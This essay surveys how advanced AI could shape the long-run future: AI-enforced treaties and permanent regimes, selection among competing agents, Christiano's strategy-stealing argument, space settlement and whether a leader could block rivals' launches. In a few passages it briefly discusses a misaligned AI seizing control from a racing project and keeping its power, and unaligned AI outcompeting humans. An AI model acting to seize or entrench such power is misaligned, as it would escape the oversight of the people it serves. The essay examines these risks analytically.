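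Suppose two states each have a 50% chance of winning a war today, but in ten years one of them will have an 80% chance. A war destroys a fifth of everything they own, and the winner takes the rest. If they fight today, each can expect 40% of the current total. In ten years, the stronger state could expect 64% from a war, so it would accept no less in a peaceful settlement, leaving the weaker state at most 36%. If the state that will be weaker cares mainly about the long run, it should therefore attack now. Both states would prefer a permanent equal split to a war today, but the state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to one.

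Rival powers could use AI to make a lasting agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to check that they do. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rival groups could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between their interests, and then give those systems enough military force to impose it. Either arrangement could avoid errors and drift using the same methods as a single ruler, so it could last just as long.

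If each country's army refuses to break the treaty, no one needs the power to override everyone else. But a jointly designed enforcer strong enough to overrule both countries would itself be a long-term-decisive entity. It would also be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, even though neither country had defeated the other.

The treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to understand the AI systems well enough to rule out secret loyalties, and be sure that neither country had a hidden factory making robots that didn't obey the treaty. The treaty would also need provisions for new technologies that made its terms absurd or gave one side an unexpected advantage. Letting the enforcer adapt the terms would risk it drifting from what the countries had agreed, but without that power it might end up enforcing rules that both had come to hate.

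A country could also make its own institutions permanent without any agreement with its neighbours. MacAskill notes that this would affect the world's long-run future if the country later became dominant, or if it could keep a share of global power.

### What the argument assumes

The case for permanence depends on AI developers having solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would need only a fairly easy version of the solution. It could rely on human-level AI, so it wouldn't have to align anything much smarter than its supervisors. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could stop everyone else from using faster, less reliable AI. Its systems might not need to share its values exactly. For example, an AI that enforced a weapons ban would be useful as long as it stopped all flagrant violations, even if it handled a few borderline cases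 differently from its creators.

But the institution gets most of these advantages only after it becomes dominant. Without them, a project that is still racing its competitors might lose control to a misaligned AI it built. That AI could use many of the same methods to keep its power, although it too would have to make sure that its copies and successors shared its goals.

Solving alignment also leaves open whom or what the AI systems should obey. If they obey a person, the regime can correct its mistakes, but it will change whenever that person does. A fixed constitution would prevent such changes, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting errors in the constitution itself. The more ways of changing the regime a ruler removes, the more important it is to get everything right first.

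The argument also assumes dominance from the beginning. Finnveden and colleagues claim that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Checking every AI system and resetting them regularly would take resources, and refusing to use better but less stable designs would mean relying on less capable systems. A ruler without rivals can accept these disadvantages, but a state with strong rivals might fall behind unless those rivals had agreed to similar restrictions.

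Finally, someone has to want permanence, as many rulers have. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, and gave his monuments names declaring that they would stand forever. After his death, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. Others were more successful at destroying what they opposed. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

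Rulers might also seek stability just to stay safe. If AI systems thought hundreds of times faster than people, and wars and political upheavals sped up to match, someone could live through centuries of turmoil in a year. To survive for a normal lifetime, a ruler might have to make society far more stable than it has ever been. Once that was done, extending control further, one period at a time, could take little extra effort.

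People with good intentions may want permanence too. MacAskill asks whether a liberal society should accept even a small risk that fascists will one day take it over. A society that makes itself permanent may be unable to reverse the decision, but a flexible one can still choose permanence later. If a flexible society had a 0.1% chance each year of making some feature of itself permanent, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 5,000. It could avoid this by making such decisions extremely unlikely forever, but that would itself be a kind of permanence.

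However, this argument doesn't show that the society would permanently fix its values in detail. Finnveden and colleagues think it's possible that almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. Under some values, it would also be wrong to make those same values permanent. People might instead permanently protect a few basic rights or prevent the use of certain weapons, and leave everything else to future votes and moral reflection. A ruler could use the same technology to protect those freedoms rather than abolish them.

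## What happens if several unconstrained agents keep competing

Suppose several powers survive the transition to advanced AI, each too strong for the others to coerce, so none has decisive power. Suppose also that they don't sign a treaty that makes their relations permanent. Each can pursue whatever it wants, but nobody chooses which will control most of the world's resources ten thousand years later. That depends on how fast each grows, and some aims leave more resources for growth than others.

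### How small differences add up

If two groups each earn 1% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of its income on music, holidays and care for the old, the first grows by 1% a year and the second by 0.9%. With continuous growth, the ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's increases by a factor of e^(0.001t) over t years, which is e⁵, or about 148, over 5,000 years. If the first group started with 1% of their combined wealth, it would end with about 60%.

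| Growth advantage | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points a year | 1.01x | 1.1x | 1.6x |
| 0.1 points a year | 1.1x | 2.7x | 148x |
| 1 point a year | 2.7x | About 22,000x | About 5 × 10²¹x |

These figures assume that growth can continue. Growing by 1% a year for 5,000 years would multiply a group's wealth by about 5 × 10²¹, which may not be physically possible. If the groups run out of new resources and each can keep what it has, the thrifty group stops gaining on the other. But AI could also speed up the process. With a growth advantage of 10 percentage points a year, the thrifty group would gain its factor of 148 in 50 years.

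Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways selection could destroy most of what people care about while the economy kept getting more productive. In one, minds running on computers buy specialised modules that do parts of their thinking better and more cheaply. They replace more and more of themselves until the modules run the economy and nobody conscious is left. In the other, conscious minds survive but stop having fun. People dance, joke and make art partly because such displays helped their ancestors win mates and allies. If agents could check one another's abilities directly, the displays might become a waste of time, and agents that did nothing but work would grow faster than the rest.

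Bostrom points out that a way of life can lose a competition without disappearing. It may keep growing and still become a tiny fraction of the total. The music lovers in the example get richer throughout the 5,000 years. They might not mind that their neighbours are richer still, but they would have reason to if the neighbours could take their wealth.

### Hanson's model of colonisation

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how selection might affect civilisations spreading through space. He asked what a region would look like long after colonists had passed through it, and whether this could explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

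His model assumes that nobody enforces property rights over empty star systems, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. Technology has stopped improving. The colonists have varied values and enough independence to act on them, and they have been spreading for long enough that selection determines who is at the frontier. Hanson calls places with usable resources *oases* and the colonists' ships *seeds*. Each generation goes through the same cycle:

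1. A seed lands at an empty oasis. Its colony grows for a time s and accumulates resources R.
2. The colony pays a fixed cost F for a launch facility and a further cost C for each seed. It can therefore launch N = (R − F)/C seeds. Faster or tougher seeds cost more.
3. The seeds travel a distance x at speed v. Collisions and breakdowns destroy most of them. If a colony has to launch A seeds for one to survive on average, the expected number of survivors is G = N/A.
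4. The survivors land and start again. The whole cycle takes T = s + x/v, plus the time needed to stop, so the colonists advance at an average speed of x/T.

If a frontier colony expects more than one of its seeds to survive and settle another oasis, it could launch fewer seeds sooner, or send them further, and its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Selection therefore favours faster colonists until going any faster would leave fewer than one expected survivor. The colonists who end up at the frontier are those whose choices maximise x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. At that maximum, G is exactly 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds that leave an oasis survives to settle another.

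As an illustration, suppose every flight covers 100 light-years at half the speed of light, one seed in a thousand survives, and stopping takes no time. A colony's choice is then how long to grow before it launches:

| Time spent growing | Seeds launched | Expected survivors | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 years | 500 | 0.5 | 21% of light speed |
| 300 years | 1,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 400 years | 10,000 | 10 | 17% |

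Colonists who wait 400 years have the most surviving seeds in each generation, but those who wait 300 years reach new oases first and are 1,000 light-years ahead after 30,000 years. Colonists who wait only 270 years are faster still, but they die out.

With so few survivors, tougher seeds are extremely valuable. If the danger is the same along the whole route, halving it raises a seed's chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million, and halving it again raises the chance to one in a thousand. A thousand of the toughest seeds would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

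However, frontier colonists don't always rush to leave. Under the same assumption about danger, Hanson finds that they stay at an oasis until its growth starts to slow, because until then waiting gives them enough extra seeds to make up for the delay.

Colonists who fall behind the frontier find many of the oases taken, so they stay longer in each place and settle for worse oases. If they have inherited the preferences of colonists at the frontier, they still care more about catching up than about building a lasting civilisation where they are. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and leave the rest, which could include most of the starlight and much of the matter in a region.

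This makes the outcome less bleak than the title suggests, because someone with other aims could arrive later and use what the first wave ignored. Hanson thinks the possibility of slower waves is perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. He notes that a wave travelling at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume (0.79³ is about 0.49).

The model also assumes that selection has a long time to work. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If colonists instead sent probes directly to distant galaxies, there would be only a few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

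The other way to escape Hanson's result is to agree on rules before the race begins. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that the mix of greedy and restrained colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Coordinating later would be much harder. In March 1998, replying to a question about the earlier model, Hanson explained that if some colonists slipped ahead of an agreed limit, the effort needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their head start.

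### Waste that nobody wants, and agents that want it

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people often confuse two problems with competition. One is that it can leave every competitor worse off than some available alternative. Suppose two civilisations race to settle 100 galaxies. Each gets 50 but burns 40% of its share to maintain its speed, leaving the equivalent of 30. Both would prefer to travel more slowly and keep all 50. An arms race has the same structure.

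Coordination can solve this problem because nobody wants the waste. The two civilisations need a way to make promises that each can rely on, and AI systems built to enforce a treaty might provide one. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many losses of this kind.

The other problem is that some values may make agents better at competing. Carlsmith's main example is an *expansion-only agent*, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. He calls such agents "locusts", although by the end of the talk he regretted the word because it implies that they are pests. An expansion-only agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people wouldn't do that, nor would one that wanted to fill it with paperclips, and those two could agree to slow down. The expansion-only agent would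 refuse, because it has no other use for the resources it would save.

An unconstrained agent might still agree to a border, since fighting uses up resources it could put into expansion. But the agreement wouldn't protect anything on the agent's own side, and the agent would have no reason to respect the border once crossing it took few resources.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

An agent with better values could try to compete by copying whatever works. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later how to use it.

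Christiano considers a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that humans would then decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources are used, on average. He credits the argument for this to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, giving the groups 99% in total.

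The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves second can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

The proof shows that there would be a strategy to steal, but not what it is. Real competitors would have to find the strategy and carry it out. Suppose humans use AI systems that only do things their owners understand and approve. A rival AI might pursue a plan too subtle for any human to understand. The humans' systems could perhaps find the same plan, but their owners might reject it as a mistake. The owners could let their systems carry out plans that no human understands, but they would then depend on having aligned those systems correctly.

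AI might also be better at pursuing some goals than others. Developers can more easily train a system to increase profits or territory, which they can measure, than to make people's lives go well by standards they haven't fully worked out. The 99 groups might then have less capable help than the AI has, even with the same number of computers.

Taylor's argument also requires the total amount of influence to stay the same, whatever the competitors do. A comment on the forum version of Carlsmith's talk raises *vacuum decay* as a possible exception. Some physicists think empty space could collapse into a more stable state, destroying everything the collapse reached. If an agent with few resources could trigger this, controlling 99% of the world's resources would not protect anyone unless somebody policed the other 1%.

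### Where copying could fail

Even with equally good AI, agents with good values may be unable or unwilling to copy some strategies.

Expansion-only agents are the clearest case. Any rival could burn through the resources in its galaxies just as fast, but if it does this everywhere, it has nothing left for the goal it was competing for. At each galaxy, it must choose between matching the expansion-only agent's speed and keeping the resources.

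A group with moral limits, such as refusing to lie, steal or attack first, has fewer options than a rival without them. These limits can also help, because others may prefer to trade or form alliances with a group they can trust, and a rival can't easily fake a long record of honesty. The problem is harder if the most productive way to run an economy involves tyranny or large numbers of suffering workers, because a group that adopted this system to keep up would create what it opposed. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal societies, which people sometimes find reassuring, covers only about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

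Some agents also have dependants to protect, such as humans. The expense may not matter much in the long run. Giving ten billion people $100,000 a year each would cost $1,000 trillion, several times what the world now produces, but less than 1% of the output of an economy a thousand times as large. But humans are easy to hurt, so an enemy could threaten them with a disease that wouldn't affect its own machines and demand concessions from whoever cared about them.

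Agents also differ in how much they care about value drift. Suppose a group earns 2% a year and spends a twentieth of that income on checking that its new AI systems share its values. It grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than a group that doesn't check, so if the two start out equally rich, the group that doesn't check will be about 148 times richer after 5,000 years. The group that checks might also turn down a promising new design because it couldn't verify it, or hesitate to send out copies of itself that might later rebel.

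Even if the careless group wins this contest, enough unchecked redesigns may leave it with successors that want nothing it originally wanted. The values that do best are those that any kind of successor can easily satisfy, such as wanting one's descendants to be powerful whatever they are like. Very rapid drift is also a disadvantage, because a line of successors that changes at random will soon lose whatever made it successful. Selection may therefore favour moderate stability, which would still be bad for anyone who wanted to preserve particular values for a million years.

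Persuasion may be unequal as well. Some values are easier to spread than others, and the easiest to spread needn't be the best. An AI with fixed goals can also try to persuade some of the humans it competes with, while being impossible to persuade itself.

Finally, agents that stop to think may lose to less careful rivals. A rival might do something terrible by its own standards because it never considered whether it should, and gain ground while the careful agent was still deciding. The assumption's emphasis on flexible influence partly addresses this problem, because a careful group could send out probes immediately, with instructions to obey later orders, and decide what to do while the probes travelled.

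Carlsmith admits that his case against the assumption is slightly unfair, because he can pick the most troublesome rival from all possible value systems. Many agents with bad values would also have rules they wouldn't break or followers they had to protect. He adds that competitiveness isn't a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land, so the winner among several kinds of agent may depend on where they compete.

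Competition could gradually produce an agent that cares only about expansion, even if none existed at the start and nobody set out to build one. Most agents want money, territory and computing power as means to something else. Those that begin to want these things for their own sake may do slightly better, and their successors may do better still by caring a little less about everything else.

### Expand now, enjoy it later

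An agent that cares about happiness could copy nearly everything an expansion-only agent does. It would spread as fast as it could until there was nothing new within reach, and only then use what it had taken to create good lives.

An agent that delays creating worthwhile lives need not fall far behind its competitors. A probe that can cross space and build a new civilisation already has to carry star maps, engineering knowledge and the software of an AI. Instructions to create worthwhile lives later, or to wait for further orders, might add a billionth to that data. The data would be only part of the probe's mass, so the extra load might slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind an identical probe without those instructions by 0.01 light-years, or less than four days' travel at the speed of light. Random differences in route and damage would affect its progress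 far more.

The patient agent could also burn some resources for speed, as long as this gained more than it destroyed. The gain is largest at the start, when one early probe can have a huge number of descendants. It shrinks as unclaimed space runs out, and the patient agent can then stop burning. Unclaimed space does run out, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. If space were infinite, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be overwhelming. In a finite race, the patient agent might claim nearly half of everything against an equally strong expansion-only rival, though it would keep this share only if it could then defend it.

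This reply works best for agents that don't care how soon good things happen. People who want to live well in the meantime would have to use resources for that while a rival put its own into expansion. The reply also doesn't help those who object to the methods. If the fastest way to expand involved great suffering among the workers who built the probes, the promise of happiness several billion years later might not justify it.

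### Could values and competition come apart?

The reply is a version of a broader claim, that values will eventually *decouple* from competition. An agent that understands its situation can see that pursuing its aims now would weaken it later, so it behaves like the most competitive agent for now and uses what it gains to pursue its aims later. If every agent does this, they all compete equally well, and selection does not affect which values survive. Whatever mixture of values existed when the agents became this sophisticated would last.

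The argument requires agents to preserve their values using few resources while everything else about them changes. Error correction and regular resets might achieve this for a ruler without rivals, but among competitors, the resources each spent on checking its successors would affect who won. Even if a mind can in principle combine any goal with any level of ability, some combinations may be much harder to build than others.

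History provides weak evidence against decoupling. The most powerful countries today aren't the ones that try hardest to control what their citizens believe, which suggests that enforcing stable values has put countries at a disadvantage. The evidence is weak because no government could ever copy its officials exactly or inspect their thoughts.

Decoupling can also be partial. If preserving values slows growth by 0.01 percentage points a year, the careful group falls behind by a factor of only 1.6 over 5,000 years. If it slows growth by 0.1 points but the race for unclaimed resources is over in 100 years, the group ends up about 10% behind. Selection becomes overwhelming only if the difference in growth rates, multiplied by how long it lasts, is large. Neither number is known, so it is hard to justify confident claims either that competition will destroy all values but one or that it won't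 matter.

Continued competition would not necessarily erase the effects of early events either. Mammals have four limbs because of fish that lived more than 350 million years ago, despite constant competition since then. Each competitor's best strategy depends on what the others are doing, so several different arrangements may be stable, and early events can determine which one a civilisation reaches. The effects of those events are much harder to predict than the effects of a ruler with fixed goals.

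### How much would be lost

A commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence will mostly be easier than attack in space at roughly 80%. On that estimate, doing nothing to prevent expansion-only agents would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

The 20% estimate depends on these agents taking everything if attack is easier and almost nothing if defence is easier. Even if defence is easier, they might take a lot by reaching empty places first. If they took a tenth, the expected loss would be 28% (20% plus a tenth of the other 80%), and if they took half, it would be 60%. The 80% probability that defence is easier is also one person's guess about the military technology of civilisations that don't exist yet. The commenter agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence weren't dominant, or while nobody knew whether it was.

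The estimate assumes that whatever the expansion-only agents take has no value, which may be wrong. Carlsmith points out that they would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. If any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might cooperate because it was useful, and constant competition might produce something as varied as an ecosystem rather than copies of a single design.

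Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and about kindness to the weak, which has little competitive value. The modules in Bostrom's scenario also suggest that intelligent work might not require a conscious worker. Carlsmith concludes that unrestricted competition might turn out to be acceptable, but could plausibly be so bad that nobody should just let it happen.

### Restricting competition, and who would do it

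Carlsmith proposes restricting competition where it favours bad values. A civilisation could forbid anyone to create expansion-only agents, or stop such agents from growing large enough to be dangerous. Broader restrictions might limit space settlement, reproduction, technological progress or the size of armies. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restriction, at least on expansion-only values.

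Preventing this selection may not be possible. The authorities would have to foresee which values were dangerous and keep watching for them indefinitely. Selection also acts inside organisations, where departments that seek bigger budgets tend to get them, so an authority could suppress every outside competitor and still change from within. And if it limited its own civilisation's growth, it might someday meet aliens who had grown without limits. Carlsmith guesses that life is rare enough that no aliens are within reach.

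Success could also be terrible. Carlsmith compares the policy to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. People who support more control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they might get a totalitarian government, or one that, like a medieval guild, keeps out newcomers who would do the job better. A society that prevented all dangerous change might stop learning, and would then be slow to notice that its rules were a mistake.

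Milder rules could avoid some of this. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggests changing which traits competition rewards, so that agents who live worthwhile lives don't fall behind. In the example of the two groups, a tax could remove the thrifty group's advantage over the music lovers without forcing anyone to stop working or take up music. It would cut the thrifty group's growth by 0.1 points a year, and the proceeds would go to projects that benefit everyone.

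But the authority would have to collect the tax from every group, including the strongest, and stop any of them from moving beyond its reach. A narrow ban on building expansion-only agents would be similarly hard to enforce. It would forbid almost nothing that ordinary people want to do, but the authority would have to inspect every powerful AI system in the civilisation and destroy some against their owners' wishes.

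An authority strong enough to overrule all the competitors would have decisive power, even if it had only ever enforced one modest rule. The competitors could avoid creating such an authority by having their own AI systems enforce the rule, but they would have to arrange this while they were still roughly equal, because a group that had already pulled well ahead would have little reason to agree.

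## Whether the first to settle space keeps what it takes

Almost everything that competing powers could ever own lies beyond the Earth. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a group that collected most of that light would have over a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. The Milky Way contains about 250 billion stars, and spacecraft could eventually reach billions of other galaxies.

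*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares taking territory in space to Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia grew 50-fold, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and the modern state is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited. A country or company with a temporary lead in space technology might gain lasting power in the same way by seizing the solar system, without attacking anyone.

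### How cheaply a civilisation could spread

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and to automate any task. A one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns, so they think a 30-gram machine, including its AI, could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their upper limit for the machine's weight is 500 tons, which comes from a much more conservative 1980 design.

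The energy would come from a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would build it by taking Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, that half the material is usable, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. The new collectors power further mining, so the work keeps speeding up. Under these assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

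On these assumptions, a project that started five years after its rival would find most of Mercury already taken. One commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks whoever starts a Dyson swarm first has a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless AGI has already given someone that advantage. Another asks whether space adds anything to the general argument that larger economies can grow faster. At a minimum, the leader in space can also use up the most convenient materials.

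Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes, which would need fuel only to slow down at the other end.

| How the probe brakes | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
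| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

Probes without a rocket would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to very distant galaxies. The launch times are for a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and guns that waste half of that power. Launching 500-ton machines instead of 30-gram ones would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journeys.

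Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust are the most vulnerable. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy so that one should survive, but the number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes each. The calculation shows that known physics probably allows expansion on this scale, but not that anyone could build the machines.

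### Why a settled star system might be easy to hold

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first receive them could keep them indefinitely. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on who received them first.

One reason to expect the first settlers to keep what they take is that an invader has to stop when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that invasion ships must carry their own braking fuel, and that accelerating this fuel takes still more energy. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fission rockets, a ship braking from half the speed of light must be about a million times as heavy at departure as on arrival. A warship that weighs 1,000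 tonnes on arrival would therefore leave weighing a billion tonnes, while the defenders could use their whole star and all its planets. At a tenth of light speed, it would need to start only about 12 times as heavy, but the journey would take five times as long.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that defenders could also surround their system with a cloud of dust, which would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. And distant neighbours would have less to fight about, because trade and communication between them would be so slow.

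Lasers don't need to brake and give no warning, but their beams can't change direction after firing. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* gives the example of an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The attacker sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could predict where a star would be by then, but not where a space habitat would be if the habitat had made small, deliberate course changes.

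These arguments are strongest for distant galaxies. *Colder War* raises the possibility that a solar system would not see attackers travelling near light speed until too late. A weapon launched from ten light years away at 99% of light speed would arrive only 37 days after the light from its launch. The same weapon launched from Andromeda would arrive about 25,000 years after the light, giving defenders plenty of time to prepare. Defending against an attack from a neighbouring star might require keeping dust clouds permanently in place, because the warning would be so short.

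An attacker that only wants to destroy things doesn't have to slow down as it arrives. It would gain no territory by destroying them, but the threat of destruction might persuade the defenders to hand some over. Large, thin solar collectors would be difficult to move out of the way, so the most efficient way to use a star may also be the hardest to protect. Defenders who chose sturdier structures would have to give up some of the star's energy.

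Attackers could also send information, which needs no fuel. *Space Settlement and the Time of Perils* says that even writers who favour settling space accept that colonies would remain exposed to dangerous information. Daniel Deudney and Émile Torres have warned of wars between planets or stars. The paper replies that distance would make such wars difficult and probably pointless, as it once did between Europe and the Americas. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because Europeans conquered most of the Americas once they could cross the Atlantic reliably.

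Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that military space now favours the attacker because of advances in weapons, in manoeuvring and in tracking other people's spacecraft. Defence could therefore be hard within the solar system, where the contest would begin, even if it is easy between galaxies.

In the past, defensive advantages such as those of castles and trenches lasted until someone invented a better way to attack. At technological maturity there would be no more such inventions, so whether settlers could keep what they take would depend largely on whether the final technologies favour attack or defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says its authors know of no canonical discussion of this question for star systems. It seems plausible that defence would have the advantage, but the case doesn't justify confidence.

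Even if defence is easy, the government that sends the probes may not keep control of what they settle, because a colony that can hold off every outsider can also hold off its founders. The founders' values would last there only if the probes carried AI systems that stayed loyal for millions of years without supervision.

### Whom each way of dividing space would favour

If star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups with the best ships and the most power when settlement begins will win them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) calls this arrangement "seizers keepers" and describes it as reasonably likely to happen by default. The arrangement rewards haste, and people who are poor or undecided when the race starts may get nothing.

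An auction would favour the rich. It would also favour bidders who care about distant places and times, since someone who mainly wants a comfortable life has little use for a galaxy millions of light years away. An agent that wanted only to expand would offer everything it had. But if the sellers shared the proceeds with everyone, people who won no galaxies would still get some of the money, which wouldn't happen if the fastest ships took everything.

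An agreed rule could favour almost anyone, depending on who wrote it. Dividing Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each about half a galaxy. But the negotiators would have to decide whether future generations and digital minds should get a share. If every digital mind counted equally, the groups that copied themselves fastest would gain the most. *How to Make the Future Better* also asks how much of space should be common property or left as nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly.

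Equal shares might not stay equal. Many people might sell a galaxy they would never visit for something they could enjoy now, so the galaxies could end up with much the same owners as if they had been auctioned. A negotiated rule could prevent this by limiting sales or keeping some galaxies under collective control. But if the rule were a mistake, defence dominance would make it very hard to correct.

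### What a head start is worth

A group that ignored the agreement and launched early wouldn't necessarily get the most territory. Suppose one fleet leaves at 98% of light speed and another leaves ten years later at 99%. The second overtakes the first after about 970 light years. In general, if the leader has speed v₁, its rival has a higher speed v₂ and the head start is H years, the rival catches up after

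H × v₁v₂/(v₂ − v₁) light years,

with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. This ignores the time needed to accelerate and brake, and the expansion of the universe.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Distance at which a ten-year head start runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 99% | 10 light years |
| 90% | 99% | 99 light years |
| 98% | 99% | 970 light years |
| 98.9% | 99% | About 9,800 light years |
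| 99% | 99% | Never |

Perhaps ten million stars lie within 970 light years of the Sun, a tiny fraction of those in the Milky Way. The leader would reach these first, but its faster rival would beat it to nearly everything else. With a ten-year head start, the leader would stay ahead as far as Andromeda only if it were no more than about four parts in a million slower than its rival.

Rushing to launch slow ships therefore secures only the nearest stars. The leader could send a faster fleet later, but it would then be relying on its technology, not its early start. Even if both fleets were equally fast, the leader would have only ten years at each destination before its rival arrived. Dismantling a planet like Mercury takes about three times as long in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. The leader's industry would probably still be much larger than anything the rival had brought, so the leader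 might be able to keep the rival out.

A head start secures distant territory only if the leader's ships are as fast as its rivals' or the leader can stop its rivals from launching. A leader that wanted to keep everything would have to stop rivals from launching faster ships until its own were nearly as fast as any ship could be.

### Could a leader stop others from launching?

Rivals would be easiest to stop while they still had to launch everything from Earth. In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of world launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the United States could use this lead to lock rivals out of space.

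Even with most of the world's rockets, the United States would need weapons to stop others from launching their own. The space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, its missile defence programme, might work. They would orbit the Earth and attack enemy missiles soon after launch. Rockets heading to orbit pass through the same region, so the interceptors could presumably attack them too.

FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes an early version of the idea, an American plan from about 35 years ago called Brilliant Pebbles, which would have put each interceptor in a satellite with its own sensor. The plan required so many launches that it would have been extremely difficult to carry out at the time, but companies such as SpaceX have since made launches much easier to obtain.

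The system needs so many satellites because each one keeps moving and is usually over the wrong part of the world. As a rough example, suppose an interceptor travels at 4 km a second and has 150 seconds to reach a missile. It can reach targets up to 600 km away, so keeping an average of one satellite within range of any given place would take about 450 evenly spread satellites. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take ten times as many. A rocket going into orbit burns for about eight minutes, so stopping one would take about 45 satellites instead of 450. Stopping space launches could therefore be easier than stopping a nuclear attack.

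Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue that space-based interceptors would be brittle and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They think Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. They assess the interceptors as a missile defence, but an adversary could use some of the same countermeasures to protect a rocket carrying a probe.

A blockade of space would also have to be almost perfect. If interceptors stopped 95% of launches, a rival that tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one rocket through, and with 100 attempts it would almost certainly succeed. One rocket might be enough if it carried a machine that could copy itself. The leader would then have to find and destroy the machine before it spread too far.

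Rivals could also fight back. The Forethought episode considers jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 13-country survey of weapons that can be used against satellites. The United States would have to protect a very concentrated launch industry. According to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, SpaceX conducts five of every six American launches.

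Shooting down another nuclear power's rockets would be an act of war. If the interceptors also threatened the rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a reason to attack them before they were all in place. Parrack expects the United States to build the interceptors but refrain from using them this way. A leader with superintelligence might be less cautious, or have better weapons than any now planned.

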